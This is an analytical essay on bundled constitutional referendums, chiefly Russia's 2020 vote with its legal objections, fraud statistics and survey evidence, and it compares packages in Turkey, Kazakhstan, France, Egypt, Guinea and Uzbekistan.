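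The 2020 law was titled "On Improving the Regulation of Certain Issues of the Organisation and Functioning of Public Authority". This title describes the changes to the president's powers reasonably well, but it hardly covers the definition of marriage or the indexation of pensions. Galimova concludes that the law was not homogeneous and that its title did not make the subject clear. Domańska says that putting so many unrelated amendments into one bill broke Russian law.

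Parliament had been lax about the requirement before. In 2008 it lengthened the terms of both the president and the Duma in one amending law, and the explanatory note argued that longer terms would bring stability and let both carry out their plans. The constitutional lawyer Natalya Taeva, in *The Law of the Russian Federation on Amendment to the Constitution* (2020), objects that one can link any two provisions of a constitution this way. She adds that the note to the 2020 bill did not create even the appearance of a connection.

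In its ruling of 16 March, the Constitutional Court declined to assess whether the new procedure for bringing the amendments into force complied with the 1998 law. It held that the amending law took priority because it was newer, more specific and of higher legal force. Taeva points out that every future amending law will also be newer and of higher force, so parliament could depart from the 1998 procedure whenever it liked. The court was discussing when the amendments would take effect, but the same reasoning would let a package of unrelated changes override the statutory requirement that changes be interrelated.

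The Venice Commission, which could only advise, published an opinion in June 2020 on the draft amendments about international decisions. The American Society of International Law summarised the proposals on that subject and on dismissing judges. The commission's broader assessment, the *Interim opinion on constitutional amendments and the procedure for their adoption* (March 2021), came about eight months after the amendments took effect. The commission criticised both the procedure and the content of the reform, according to Tretyak, a Russian law professor who saw some positive aspects in it.

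### The official campaign

The amending law required national state broadcasters to give the election authorities at least 15 minutes of free airtime a week on each channel to inform citizens about the vote. It gave opponents of the amendments no airtime and did not distinguish between informing people and persuading them. According to Andreychuk's *Where was the “people’s will” in Russia’s “referendum”?*, the Central Election Commission said on its website that the dynamic shape of the official logo represented the positive changes ahead.

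The campaign concentrated on the parts of the package that most people liked. Andreychuk writes that state media covered the social guarantees, about a tenth of the package, and left out the reset and the redistribution of power. Belov, who is less critical of the reform, also found that official information focused on social guarantees and matters such as the responsible treatment of animals rather than the political system. Putin's name hardly appeared in the promotional material, according to *Election Monitors Find 'Unprecedented' Levels Of Fraud In Russian Vote*.

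Opponents had few ways to reach voters. Media outlets and billboard owners refused their advertisements, two of the three largest social networks banned political advertising, and pandemic rules prohibited demonstrations. The state communications regulator blocked the website of the campaign against the amendments.

Belov and Andreychuk disagree about how much this mattered. Belov says that anyone interested could easily find all the relevant information, whereas Andreychuk thinks most citizens had no real chance to hear the other side. Both may be right, since people don't search for missing information unless they suspect it is missing. The campaign is better evidence of what officials expected to win votes than of what did win them. Only surveys and experiments on voters' reasons can show the latter.

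The authorities had invited people to vote for pensions and family values. After the vote, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the result a triumphant referendum on trust in Putin.

### Evidence of fraud

The official result is not a reliable count of what voters chose. Domańska cites media reports that, before the vote, the presidential administration had set regional officials targets of 60% turnout and 70% support, and the official figures exceeded both. Almost 60 million people had already voted by the main voting day, many at makeshift stations in courtyards and workplaces, where observers could do little monitoring. The monitoring group Golos received more than 2,100 complaints, some from people whose employers had made them vote, according to The Moscow Times' *Data Scientist Claims ‘Staggering’ Fraud at Russia’s Constitution Vote*.

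Kobak and colleagues looked for signs of invented results in the returns from 96,765 polling stations. Russian stations report numbers of ballots, not percentages, so in an honest count a result of exactly 85.0% should be about as common as one of 85.3%. An official who wants to report exactly 85% from 1,020 ballots must record 867 yes votes. That number looks ordinary by itself, but if many officials aim for round percentages, those percentages will appear too often across the country.

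Unusually many polling stations reported results at almost every whole percentage above roughly 70% turnout and 75% support. Researchers simulated honest counting to estimate how many stations would report whole percentages by chance. The real returns contained 3,670 more such stations than that estimate, a record for federal votes since 2000. In the small town of Klintsy, nearly all the odd-numbered stations reported a turnout of 90% and the even-numbered ones 91%.

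This method shows that officials falsified results, but not how many votes they added. The physicist Sergey Shpilkin estimates that number by comparing turnout with support, since false yes ballots raise both. Suppose that 450 of a station's 1,000 registered voters take part and 292 of them, or 65%, vote yes. If officials then add 350 false yes ballots, turnout rises to 80% and support to about 80%.

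Polling stations in the 2020 vote formed two clusters. One centred on about 43% turnout and 65% support, and the other had at least 70% turnout and 75% support. The round percentages appeared only in the second cluster. The official national result fell between the two, where there were few stations.

Shpilkin treats the lower cluster as a guide to the genuine vote. Meduza's *Here’s why statisticians are calling Putin’s constitutional plebiscite the most fraudulent vote* (2020) reports his estimates of 65% support on a turnout of about 45%. That would mean about 32 million real yes votes, or 30% of all eligible voters, compared with the official 57.7 million. The difference is almost 26 million votes, but Shpilkin told Forbes Russia that up to 22 million might be fraudulent, so the figure is only approximate.

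The model may count real differences between places as fraud, because villages that support the government may also vote in larger numbers. It can also miss fraud in parts of the Caucasus, where Meduza notes that almost every station reports extreme results, which leaves no honest ones for comparison. The method cannot detect coercion, since a factory worker who votes yes while a manager watches casts a real ballot. The round percentages make it very hard to deny that fraud took place, but its scale is much less certain.

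If Shpilkin's estimate is roughly right, the yes side would still have won by nearly two to one among those who voted, so fraud alone does not explain why the package passed. But a 45% turnout would have been too low for a valid referendum on a new constitution. The package could pass at that turnout only because the government had written separate rules for this vote.

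## Did the popular clauses win the Russian vote?

The popular clauses gave many Russians a reason to vote yes, but the package might have passed without those clauses. In a 2021 experiment, reminding people of one popular clause raised support for the package from a minority to a majority. In a survey taken just after the vote, most yes voters said they had mainly been thinking of something other than the term reset. But in polls from 2020, more people approved of the reset than disapproved, so it might have passed on its own.

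### Reminding people of one clause

Hale (2021) registered an experiment on the Russian package in *Conservative Values and Term Limits* before the interviews began, and published the results in November 2025. In spring 2021, interviewers telephoned 900 adults in St Petersburg and the Arkhangelsk region. They reminded everyone that the previous summer's vote had covered about a hundred changes, and asked how they would vote on the same changes today. A random third heard no example of the changes, another third heard that they included defining marriage as a union of a man and a woman, and the rest heard that they included letting the current president run for two more terms.

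| Example given | Respondents | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | 39% |
| Marriage clause | 299 | 65% |
| Term reset | 299 | about 46% |

In the group that heard no example, 48% would have voted no, so the package would have lost. With groups of this size, chance could produce a difference of up to about 8 points. The 26-point gain from the marriage clause is far larger than that, but the 7-point gain from the reset could be due to chance.

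Most of the gain came from people who did not support Putin. Hale scored respondents on 13 questions about sex, family, religion and the role of women. Among those who would not vote for Putin, the most consistent moral conservatives became 74 points more likely to vote yes after hearing about the marriage clause, while the least conservative did not change their answers. Putin's own supporters reacted to the marriage clause about as favourably as they did to the reset, so he did not lose liberal supporters over it.

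In a national survey taken in the same weeks, 28% of adults were moral conservatives who didn't support Putin. They resemble the pension seekers in the hundred-voter example, with marriage in place of pensions, although the experiment did not show how strongly they objected to a longer presidency.

Hale had earlier doubted that such appeals worked. In Science Norway's *Do Putin's religion and homophobia tactics rally support for him?*, he drew on the same research project to say that Putin's conservative rhetoric could often lose him more support among liberals than it gained among conservatives. Less than a third of Russians said they followed Putin's opinions on religion and sexual orientation. Both findings can be true, because a person can ignore the president's opinions and still vote for a marriage clause. But the experiment did not show the loss among liberals.

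### What the experiment measured

All three groups were voting on the same package, so the experiment measured the effect of drawing attention to a clause, not the effect of adding it to the package. This makes it a good test of the official campaign, which advertised the popular clauses and said little about the reset, but a weaker test of bundling. To test bundling directly, researchers would have to ask one random group about the whole package, another about the reset alone, and a third about the popular clauses alone.

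Some people may also have answered as if the question were about marriage rather than the package. Hale thinks this unlikely, because 82% supported traditional marriage when asked directly, well above the 65% who would have voted for the package. But that difference shows only that not everyone answered about marriage. If 60% of the group had answered about marriage and 40% about the package, the result could also have been about 65%.

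The results give little support to the idea that the package depended on voters overlooking the reset. *Conservative Values and Term Limits* (2021), the analysis plan filed with the registration, predicted that mentioning the reset would lower support, but support rose slightly. In the national survey, 64% of respondents correctly identified the reset as part of the package when shown a short list, and 75% identified the marriage clause.

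Voters may have known less in 2020. The Levada Center (2020), an independent pollster that the Russian government has labelled a foreign agent, found in February that 64% of people had no clear understanding of the main amendments. But the reset had not yet been proposed, and voters had until July to hear about it.

The two regions studied have historically been more liberal than most of Russia, so Hale expects a national experiment would have found an effect at least as large. But St Petersburg did not stand out in 2020. In the exit poll in VCIOM's *Opinion Monitoring* (2020), 69.6% of the city's voters who answered said they had voted yes, against 71.2% in the whole sample.

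In the 2021 group that heard no example, only 45% of those who took a side chose yes. This figure is not directly comparable with the result at the polls, since the experiment included Arkhangelsk and people who hadn't voted in 2020. Even so, the package seems to have had much less support in the experiment than at the polls. A popular clause that raises support for a package from 39% may add less to one that already has a majority.

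The 1,500 people in the national survey also reported how they had voted the year before. About 39% of adults, or 66% of those who had voted, reported voting yes. The most morally conservative were 53 percentage points more likely to report a yes vote than the least conservative, after allowing for demographic differences and approval of Putin. But people misremember old votes, and their errors tend to match their current views, so this link may reflect opinion in 2021 better than behaviour in 2020. The experiment avoided this problem by using a question about a repeat vote, but its results therefore can't show how many votes the marriage clause won the first time.

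### The missing pension group

The registered design had four groups and 1,200 respondents. The fourth group was to hear about the yearly indexing of pensions. The analysis plan predicted that both the pension clause and the marriage clause would raise support, and that the neediest people would respond most to the pension clause.

The published results cover 900 people and include nothing about pensions. According to a note in the article, the remaining 300 respondents in the two regions went into a different study. That is the planned size of one group, so they may be the people who heard about pensions, but the article does not say so. The research project's full data were planned for release in 2026, which might allow others to check.

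The missing pension group matters because economic promises were prominent in the official campaign. *Conservative Values and Authoritarian Support*, another registration from the same survey, proposed that conservative values matter less to Russian voters than support for Putin and the desire for economic results. The published experiment shows that a moral clause can attract votes, but not that it attracts more than a pension clause.

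### The reasons voters gave

In *Building voting coalitions in electoral authoritarian regimes*, Chaisty and Whitefield (2023) asked Russians why they had voted as they did. They surveyed 1,200 people by telephone between 20 July and 11 August 2020, while memories of the vote were fresh. Each respondent gave one main reason, from choices that included the reset, social benefits, family and traditional values, and changes to the balance of power between institutions.

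The researchers defined Putin's core voters as people who would vote for him again and thought the government worked effectively for most of society. These voters made up only about a quarter of the electorate. The researchers called those who would vote for Putin but were critical of the government "vulnerables" because he might lose them.

| Main reason | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the reform for the reset | 17% | "The electorate", probably people who voted or deliberately abstained |
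| Voting yes for the reset | 47% | Putin's core voters |
| Voting for the reset | about 25% | Putin's "vulnerables" |
| Voting yes for social benefits | 43% | Yes voters outside Putin's core |

The reset was apparently the main reason for somewhat more than a quarter of yes voters. The 17% is not a share of all adults, and a note to the paper suggests a narrower base, because it says that the figures include deliberate abstainers. The researchers weighted their sample to give 65% yes on a turnout of 42%, which makes yes voters about 27% of adults. If 17% of all adults had voted yes for the reset, they would have been more than 60% of yes voters, yet even in Putin's core only 47% gave that reason.

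Chaisty and Whitefield conclude that the added clauses secured the victory, even allowing for fraud. They note that potential defectors and yes voters outside Putin's camp tended to be poorer or to favour more state control of the economy. Such voters had good reason to want a pension guarantee. Traditional and patriotic clauses also seem to have attracted voters from outside the core, though social benefits were the larger attraction.

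But a person's main reason for voting yes may not have been decisive. Someone who cared most about pensions might also have liked the reset enough to vote for it without the pension clause. A poll that asks for only one reason cannot identify such people. A better question here would have been whether yes voters would still have voted yes without the social benefits.

The added clauses may also have put some people off. The second most common reason for voting no concerned the balance of power between institutions, including a larger role for parliament and a two-term limit for future presidents. Chaisty and Whitefield infer that these voters thought the reform restrained the presidency too much. That fits their finding that no voters and abstainers included more opponents of democracy than yes voters did. But some of the voters who cited the balance of power may have thought the reform restrained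 the presidency too little, since it also gave the president new powers over ministers and judges.

### Moral clauses and material ones

The two studies reached different findings about what attracted voters, but they measured different things, and neither tested marriage and pensions in the same way. The experiment found a large effect from marriage, while the survey found that material benefits mattered more to yes voters outside Putin's core support.

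A reminder works best on people who aren't already thinking about the clause. If nearly everyone associated the package with pensions, mentioning pensions again would change few answers, even if pensions were the reason many people supported the package. The analysis plan therefore gave more weight to the comparison with the reset group than to the comparison with the group that heard no example. The marriage group was about 19 points ahead of the reset group.

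Someone could also name pensions as the main reason for a yes vote in August 2020 and respond to a mention of marriage the following spring. Together, the results suggest that different popular clauses in a package can attract different people. They do not show which clause won the most votes.

### How popular was each clause?

Most of the clause-by-clause polls asked whether a change was important, not whether people would vote for it. TASS's *Two-thirds of Russians ready to take part in vote on constitutional amendments* gives such figures, which the head of the state pollster VCIOM presented on 25 February 2020 to the working group collecting amendments. Access to good health care came first, with 97% calling it important, followed by support for children (96%), a minimum wage no lower than the subsistence level (95%) and yearly pension increases (94%).

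Two weeks before the reset appeared, the people advising on the package therefore knew which of its clauses almost everyone liked.

VCIOM's *Opinion Monitoring* (2020) reports that on 29 March, 91% thought it important to put yearly pension indexing in the constitution, and 65% thought the same of the reset. When the pollster asked whether people supported the reset, only 57% said yes. The importance figures probably overstate support for the other clauses somewhat too, but a clause that 91% consider important is unlikely to lack majority support.

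The Expert Institute of Social Research, a non-profit organisation, commissioned a VCIOM poll taken on 29–31 March. TASS's *Poll shows Russians consider constitutional amendments on sovereignty extremely vital* reports that 89% of respondents thought the clause against falsifying history was crucial, compared with 87% for borders and territorial integrity and 74% for the priority of the constitution over international law.

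Yabloko (2020), a liberal opposition party, commissioned a Levada Center poll in June that asked people to choose between Putin's package and a rival one the party had helped draft. 25% chose Putin's package, 28% chose the rival and 26% opposed both. The poll did not test the clauses in Putin's package separately.

Later in the same poll, after hearing each of the rival's clauses separately, 74% said they supported the rival package as a whole. The two questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests how much attractive clauses can help a package when respondents don't have to choose between it and another. On the real ballot, Putin's package also had attractive clauses and no rival. In a VCIOM poll on 2 June, 61% of those willing to take part said they would vote for it and 21% against. Even supporters of the Communist Party, which called for a no vote, favoured it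 by 43% to 39%.

### Was the reset really unpopular?

The usual explanation of the Russian package assumes that voters would have rejected the reset alone. Four national polls give reason to doubt this.

| Dates in 2020 | Pollster | Question about | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–25 March | Levada | The amending law, including the reset | 48% | 47% |
| 22 March | VCIOM | The reset | 51% | 39% |
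| 29 March | VCIOM | The reset | 57% | 33% |
| 27–28 June | Levada | The reset | 52% | 44% |

The first question is the least useful of the four because it mixed the reset with the rest of the law. In the same March survey, the Levada Center found that 46% wanted Putin to remain president after 2024 and 40% did not. Earlier polls showed that Russians had long supported term limits in general, but many were evidently willing to make an exception for Putin.

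The June poll is the most informative because the Levada Center compared people's views of the reset with how they had voted or intended to vote. Among yes voters, 89% approved of the reset and 10% did not. Among those who planned to vote no or spoil their ballots, 10% approved and 88% did not. Across both groups, about 65% approved of the reset and about 70% supported the package, so the other clauses seem to have added about 5 points among people who had decided how to vote.

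The question described the reset and its effect on Putin's future. Yes voters who had overlooked the clause would have learned of it from the interviewer and could then have said they disliked it, but very few did.

However, approval of individual clauses may partly result from support for the package. A person who has decided to vote yes because of a pension may play down their objections to the rest, especially in the last days of a one-sided campaign. Approving of a clause in a telephone interview also takes less conviction than going out to vote for it.

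### How many votes did the popular clauses need to add?

Whether the popular clauses won the vote depends on how far ahead the yes side really was. If the true result was 65% to 35%, as in the weighted survey, the package would have lost only if more than 23% of yes voters had switched to no, or more than 46% had stayed at home. The 10% of yes voters who disapproved of the reset were too few to reverse that result, even if all of them had voted no.

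In Chaisty and Whitefield's unweighted sample, however, 44% of voters had voted no. If the result was 56% to 44%, it would have been overturned if about 11% of yes voters had switched sides, and the 10% who disliked the reset would have come close to that. The weighted result relies on Shpilkin's estimate of the genuine vote, which is uncertain. The popular clauses could have been decisive if the vote was this close, but nothing else in the evidence suggests that it was.

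The clauses may have done more to bring supporters to the polls than to change anyone's mind. More than 70% of Putin's core voters took part, but on average less than half of the other groups did. Someone who mildly approved of the reset might not have bothered to vote for it alone but might have voted for a pension. Since most yes voters named something other than the reset as their main reason, turnout among them could have been much lower without the popular clauses.

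A separate question on Putin's terms could also have brought out more opponents. In the Levada Center's June poll, a quarter of respondents said they would not take part. Of these, 38% doubted that the vote would be honest and 32% thought nothing depended on their vote. Another 4% objected, without prompting, to voting on everything as one package. Separate questions would have removed only the last objection, so it is unclear how many of the opponents who stayed home would have voted.

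### Can the polls be trusted?

Fear of giving the wrong answer could affect all of this evidence. Researchers sometimes test for it with a list experiment. They ask one random group how many politicians on a list they support, but not which ones. Another group gets the same list with Putin's name added. The difference between the two averages estimates his support without requiring anyone to say whether they support him.

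Frye and Gehlbach (2022), in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, a memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, report that such experiments pointed to mostly sincere support in 2015 but left considerably more doubt in 2020 and 2021. That doubt matters for the Levada figures on the reset, because if only 4 in every 100 people said they approved when they really disapproved, opinion in June was evenly divided.

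Fear is a poor explanation for the effect of the marriage clause. VCIOM conducted the experiment's interviews, so some respondents may have wanted to please the state. But they would have had at least as much reason to say yes after hearing about Putin's extra terms, and that example had a much smaller effect. Hale also observes that a majority of those who heard no example told the interviewer they would not vote yes.

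The Moscow Times' *Exit Poll Shows Russians Strongly Backing Constitution Reforms* (2020) reported that the official pollster VCIOM published a figure of 76% in favour two days before voting ended. openDemocracy's *Opinion polls are being used to cover up a divided society* argues that published poll results had little to do with people's real attitudes to the reform.

The Expert Institute commissioned the exit poll as well. Its final result was 71.2% in favour, but 30.1% of the voters approached refused to answer. Support was between 73% and 77% on each early voting day but only 65.2% on 1 July, which is very close to Shpilkin's estimate of the genuine vote. The higher early figures may reflect pressure from employers, though supporters may also have voted sooner.

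### Evidence from other countries

The political scientists Baturo and Elgie, and separately Dawson and Young, describe leaders elsewhere who combine changes that let them escape term limits with reforms that look technical or democratic. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt show that leaders who get around the limits can stay in office much longer. These findings explain why a leader would try bundling, but they don't measure how many votes it brings.

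Comparing how often packages and single questions pass would not show whether popular clauses win votes either. Leaders who expect voters to refuse a longer term have the most reason to add popular clauses, so packages might pass no more often than single questions even if the clauses helped. There are also few defeats to study in autocracies.

Corrales faced a similar problem in studying Latin American presidents who tried to escape term limits between 1988 and 2016. Those with more extreme ideologies succeeded more often, but he could not tell whether extremism had helped them change the constitution or had resulted from the change.

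## Which other governments have won votes on such packages?

Napoleon III of France won a package vote in 1870, and governments in Turkey, Egypt, Guinea, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan have won others since 2010. Researchers have studied the Russian vote more closely than any of these. Independent observers doubted several of the official figures below.

| Vote | What the single question covered | Official yes vote | Official turnout |
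|---|---|---|---|
| France, May 1870 | Ten years of liberal reforms and a revised constitution | about 82% | over 80% |
| Turkey, September 2010 | 26 amendments | 58% | 74% |
| Egypt, April 2019 | A list of amendments | 89% | 44% |
| Guinea, March 2020 | A new constitution | about 90% | about 60% |
| Uzbekistan, April 2023 | A new version of the constitution | 90% | 85% |
| Kazakhstan, March 2026 | A new constitution | 87% | 73% |

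### Turkey in 2010

Turks voted on a package of constitutional amendments on 12 September 2010, thirty years to the day after a military coup. The constitution the generals left behind did more to protect the state from its citizens than to protect citizens from the state, and there was wide support for changing it. Houston recounts that most earlier amendments had passed through agreements between the governing party and the opposition. In 2010 Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) had no such agreement. Its proposals won more than three-fifths but less than two-thirds of the votes in parliament, and Turkish law requires a referendum when amendments pass with a majority of that size. Erdoğan therefore had to hold a popular vote, unlike Putin ten years later, but he did not have to combine the proposals into a single question.

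Members of parliament voted on the articles one at a time, and an article that would have made it harder to ban political parties fell three votes short. The public had to accept or reject the rest together.

The clauses that expanded executive power concerned the judiciary. The Constitutional Court grew from 11 regular members to 17. Parliament, where the AKP had a majority, would elect three members. The president, Abdullah Gül, a former AKP prime minister, would appoint the others, mostly from lists drawn up by courts and other bodies. The council that appoints, transfers and disciplines judges and prosecutors, known by its Turkish initials as the HSYK, grew from 7 members to 22. Ordinary judges and prosecutors would elect ten of these, and the president would choose four. The justice minister had chaired the smaller council and kept that role in the larger one, though Houston presents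 it as a result of the vote.

The AKP had reason to want different judges. The Constitutional Court had blocked the party's attempt to lift a ban on headscarves in education, and in 2008 the court came within one vote of banning the AKP.

Most of the other amendments had few opponents. Besides creating the ombudsman and the collective bargaining rights (which did not include a right to strike), they allowed special measures to promote equality for women, let individuals take human rights complaints to the Constitutional Court and stopped military courts from trying civilians in peacetime. The most prominent repealed the article that shielded the leaders of the 1980 coup from prosecution. The repeal allowed Kenan Evren, the general who led the coup, to be prosecuted, and he received a life sentence in 2014 at age 96.

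Many liberals supported the package because they distrusted the old judiciary more than they distrusted Erdoğan. Under the old rules, the senior courts nominated most members of the judicial council and the council chose most of the senior judges, so a small group largely chose its own successors. Elections in which thousands of ordinary judges could vote looked like an improvement. Some liberals campaigned under the slogan "Not enough, but yes".

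Foreign governments had similar reasons. Turkey was negotiating to join the European Union, which had pressed it for years to create an ombudsman and reduce the army's role. President Obama telephoned Erdoğan to congratulate him, and the Venice Commission's first assessment of the amendments' content was favourable, according to Houston. But the analyst Senem Aydın Düzgit, whom Houston cites, wrote within days that the government had gone against the commission by combining all the amendments in a single vote.

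Houston's own account contradicts her claim that no one noticed the illiberal side of the judicial changes. The two main opposition parties attacked those changes, secular voters worried that the ruling party would control the judges, and the people who demanded separate votes had understood the package well. Kurdish groups boycotted the vote. Most of the foreign and liberal supporters had also seen the judicial clauses but misjudged how the government would use them.

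Judges and prosecutors first elected their ten members of the council in October 2010. The original amendment would have let each of them vote for only one candidate, which gives minorities a chance of winning a seat. The Constitutional Court had struck out that rule in July, after an opposition challenge, so each voter could choose a full list. A list favoured by the justice ministry swept the election. Early in 2011 parliament enlarged the two highest appeal courts, and the new council appointed more than 200 judges to them.

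The government's hold was weaker than it seemed, because many of the new judges were close to the religious movement of Fethullah Gülen, then an ally of the AKP. The alliance broke down, and in December 2013 prosecutors opened corruption cases against people close to the government. Parliament responded in 2014 by giving the justice minister more control over the council. After a failed coup in July 2016, the council suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors in a single day. In 2017 Turks approved a presidential system in another single-question vote. The package also ended the elections among judges that the 2010 vote had introduced and let the president and parliament choose the whole council.

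The 2010 vote made it easier for Turkey to move away from democracy, because a council elected under the new rules chose the senior judges. Houston sees the vote as the turning point, but the ordinary law, purge and second popular vote that followed each contributed at least as much.

It is uncertain whether the judicial clauses would have lost on their own. The package won 58% of the vote and would have failed if about one in seven yes voters had voted no, so the popular clauses could have decided the result by winning over a fairly small share of voters. But many AKP supporters resented the old judiciary and may have wanted the judicial changes most of all.

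### Kazakhstan in 2026

Kazakhstan's vote of 15 March 2026 began as a proposal for a single-chamber parliament. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in office since 2019, made the proposal in September 2025 and planned a vote for 2027. In November he announced that the changes had grown into a new constitution, according to ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A 130-member commission started work in January. The final text came out on 12 February, 31 days before the vote.

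Members of the commission said they replaced the old constitution instead of amending it because their changes affected over 84% of the text, and a 2016 law requires a new version of any legal act when amendments cover more than half of it. ODIHR points out that this law does not apply to the constitution. The commission could therefore have proposed amendments, which the government could have divided among several questions.

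The new constitution gives the president more control over appointments, though parliament keeps a role in many of them. He used to choose three of the seven members of the Central Election Commission, while the two chambers of parliament chose two each. Now he appoints all seven with the consent of the new parliament, the Kurultai. He also needs its consent to appoint the vice-president, the prime minister and the judges of the Constitutional Court, according to a summary of the implementing laws in the newspaper *Vremya*. ODIHR found that the new text removes the need for parliament's consent for some other senior posts. If the Kurultai repeatedly rejects his nominees for certain positions, he can dissolve it, so it has less reason to reject them. After dissolving it, he can make laws himself until voters elect a new one.

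Officials presented even some of these changes as limits on power. According to OSW's *Kazakhstan's new constitution*, they described the reform as a move from a "super-presidential" system to strong checks and balances, and said the vice-presidency would strengthen pluralism. The president chooses the vice-president, who takes over if the president dies or resigns. A new People's Council, which can propose laws and referendums, is meant to protect citizens' interests, but the president appoints its members.

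The package also had clauses with no obvious connection to the president's powers. Kupbayeva's *Referendum on new Constitution* mentions new provisions on citizens' rights, the protection of personal data, and marriage as a union between a man and a woman. On the day the constitution took effect, the Astana Times published Kemelova's *Kazakhstan’s New Constitution Ushers in Citizen-Centered Era of Governance and Rights* (2026). Officials stressed rights and modern government more than money, whereas the Russian campaign made promises about pensions.

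Nobody knows how popular these clauses were, because the authorities also controlled polling. The election commission refused to let the polling group Demoscope poll people on the reform, saying it had foreign funding. A journalist was fined after asking on social media whether people would take part, a question six people had answered. According to OSW, the only organisation allowed to publish a survey was a government-linked institute, which reported 78% support.

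Critics objected that voters had to accept or reject everything together, but these critics had little chance to campaign on the issue. No party or organisation openly called for a no vote. The election commission said it was not responsible for explaining the content of the constitution, and ODIHR learned that the coalition campaigning for a yes had been given that task. Official turnout in Almaty, the largest city, was only 32.82%, less than half the national figure. OSW suggests that people there may have stayed away as a safer form of protest.

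### Did Kazakhs vote for a term reset?

The new text did not openly give Tokayev more time in office. The constitution had limited presidents to a single seven-year term since 2022, when Tokayev said this rule would not be open to review. Parliament had also changed the referendum law so that no referendum could alter the rule, and Kupbayeva reported after the March vote that it remained. Observers still suspected that his term count would be reset. The day after the vote, Chatham House's *Kazakhstan referendum* (2026) said that Tokayev could use the result to justify another term. OSW thought he was more likely to prepare a successor, since he had said he would step down in 2029.

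The constitution took effect on 1 July. Radio Azattyq reported that six days later the Constitutional Court ruled, at Tokayev's request, that he may run again. The new text bars anyone from being elected president more than once "in accordance with the Constitution", and according to Garanin (2026) in *Vremya*, the judges took this to mean only the 2026 constitution. They added that any limit on the right to hold office must be explicit, so terms under the old constitution, which the text did not mention, did not count.

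The argument is legally possible, but the judges had a personal interest in it. The same ruling covered other posts that a person may hold only once, including their own. Under the new constitution, the whole court needed reappointment that autumn at the latest, and the ruling confirmed that its members were eligible. The court's president had also chaired the commission that drafted the text. The commission could have made earlier terms count by adding one sentence, but it did not.

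This makes the Kazakh reset harder for voters to judge than the Russian one. Russians who read the amendments could see a paragraph exempting Putin, while Kazakhs who read the whole draft found a strict limit and had to guess how a court would interpret it four months later. Even a separate question on presidential terms might not have helped them, since a question about keeping the one-term rule would probably have passed easily.

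The court's decision is final, but Tokayev has not said whether he will run. In August he called the question premature, Radio Azattyq reported, and according to Forbes Kazakhstan he promised an answer in 2027. If he runs in 2029 and wins, he could stay in office until 2036, as could Putin.

Tokayev has already used the other new powers. In the first election to the Kurultai, on 23 August, the pro-government Adilet party won 71% of the vote, according to ABC News' *Kazakhstan's pro-government party wins parliamentary election* (2026). Every party on the ballot supported the president's policies, and independent candidates could no longer stand. ODIHR's *Kazakhstan’s elections were technically well prepared, but took place in an environment* (2026) noted marked differences between the turnout its observers saw and the official figures. On 31 August Tokayev appointed Erlan Karin, a close adviser,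 as vice-president (Xinhua, *Kazakhstan appoints vice president*, 2026). Deputies had approved him by 141 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to Radio Azattyq. In the spring, OSW had named Karin as the likely choice.

### France, Egypt, Guinea and Uzbekistan

On 8 May 1870, Napoleon III asked French voters to approve the liberal reforms made since 1860 and ratify the constitutional text that completed them. The reforms made ministers responsible to parliament and gave the elected chamber more say over laws. The text also kept the throne in the Bonaparte family, let the emperor appeal directly to the people, and allowed changes to the constitution only if he proposed them. In a proclamation before the vote, he told the French that a yes would make it easier to pass the crown to his son.

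Republicans had demanded reforms like these for years, but they could not approve them without also approving the Empire, so most of their leaders called for a no vote. Two ministers, Louis Buffet and Napoléon Daru, had already resigned in a dispute over the emperor's right to call such votes. The yes side won by about 7.4 million votes to 1.6 million, although Paris and several other large cities voted no. In the French package, unlike the later ones, the popular part itself reduced the ruler's power. The emperor gave up some authority and received a new mandate for the rest, but defeat by Prussia brought the Empire down less than four months later.

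Egypt's amendments of April 2019 lengthened presidential terms from four years to six. A temporary article that applied only to President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi extended his current term to 2024 and let him run for another, so he could stay in office until 2030. Other changes gave him more control over senior judicial appointments and described the army as a guardian of the constitution. The same ballot question also reserved a quarter of the seats in the lower house for women and promised fair representation for workers, farmers, young people, Christians and people with disabilities. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 April, and Egyptians abroad started voting three days later, which left almost no time to organise a demand for separate questions. The authorities blocked an online petition against the amendments. Reporters saw people receive food parcels after voting.

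In Guinea, President Alpha Condé was nearing the end of his second and last permitted term when he put a new constitution to a vote on 22 March 2020. It banned female genital mutilation and child marriage, and gave husbands and wives equal rights in divorce. Guinean law already prohibited genital mutilation, so that ban, like many of the Russian guarantees, mainly gave an existing rule constitutional status. The new constitution kept the two-term limit but lengthened each term from five years to six, and had no provision on whether earlier terms counted. Condé's supporters argued that they did not. The Constitutional Court accepted his candidacy, and he won a third term in October.

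The Guinean opposition rejected the whole vote and boycotted it, so it did not campaign for separate questions. Dozens of people died in violence around polling day. Soldiers overthrew Condé in September 2021, less than a year into his new term, and dissolved the constitution.

On 30 April 2023, Uzbekistan's voters approved changes to about two-thirds of the constitution. The new text declared the country a "social state", extended the state's duties on housing, education and health, and banned the death penalty, which Uzbekistan had already abolished in 2008. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven and reset the count of terms President Shavkat Mirziyoyev had served. He called and won an early election that July, and could now stay in office until 2037.

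A draft of the Uzbek package published in 2022 would have removed the right of Karakalpakstan, an autonomous region in the west, to secede. Large protests followed in July of that year, and at least 21 people died when the security forces put them down. Mirziyoyev then withdrew the changes on Karakalpakstan before the vote. Had he kept them, voters in April could have rejected them only by rejecting the whole package.

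### What the cases share and where they differ

In all six votes, the side that stood to gain power also decided what went into the question, and no outside body could make it split the package. As in Russia, many of the benefits required little of the government, but some were valuable. Turks can still take complaints to the Constitutional Court, and the French emperor's opponents had long wanted the reforms in his package.

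These packages varied more in how they extended a leader's time in office. Egypt's and Uzbekistan's did so openly. Guinea and Kazakhstan adopted new constitutions that did not mention earlier terms, and later relied on judges to restart the count. Turkey's 2010 package did not change terms, but strengthened the government through the courts. ABC News' *Kazakhstan's top court rules that President Tokayev can seek another term* (2026) also lists Belarus and Tajikistan among the former Soviet republics whose leaders have used constitutional changes to stay longer. The three most recent votes in the table each covered an entire constitution, the form that rules against packages most often allow.

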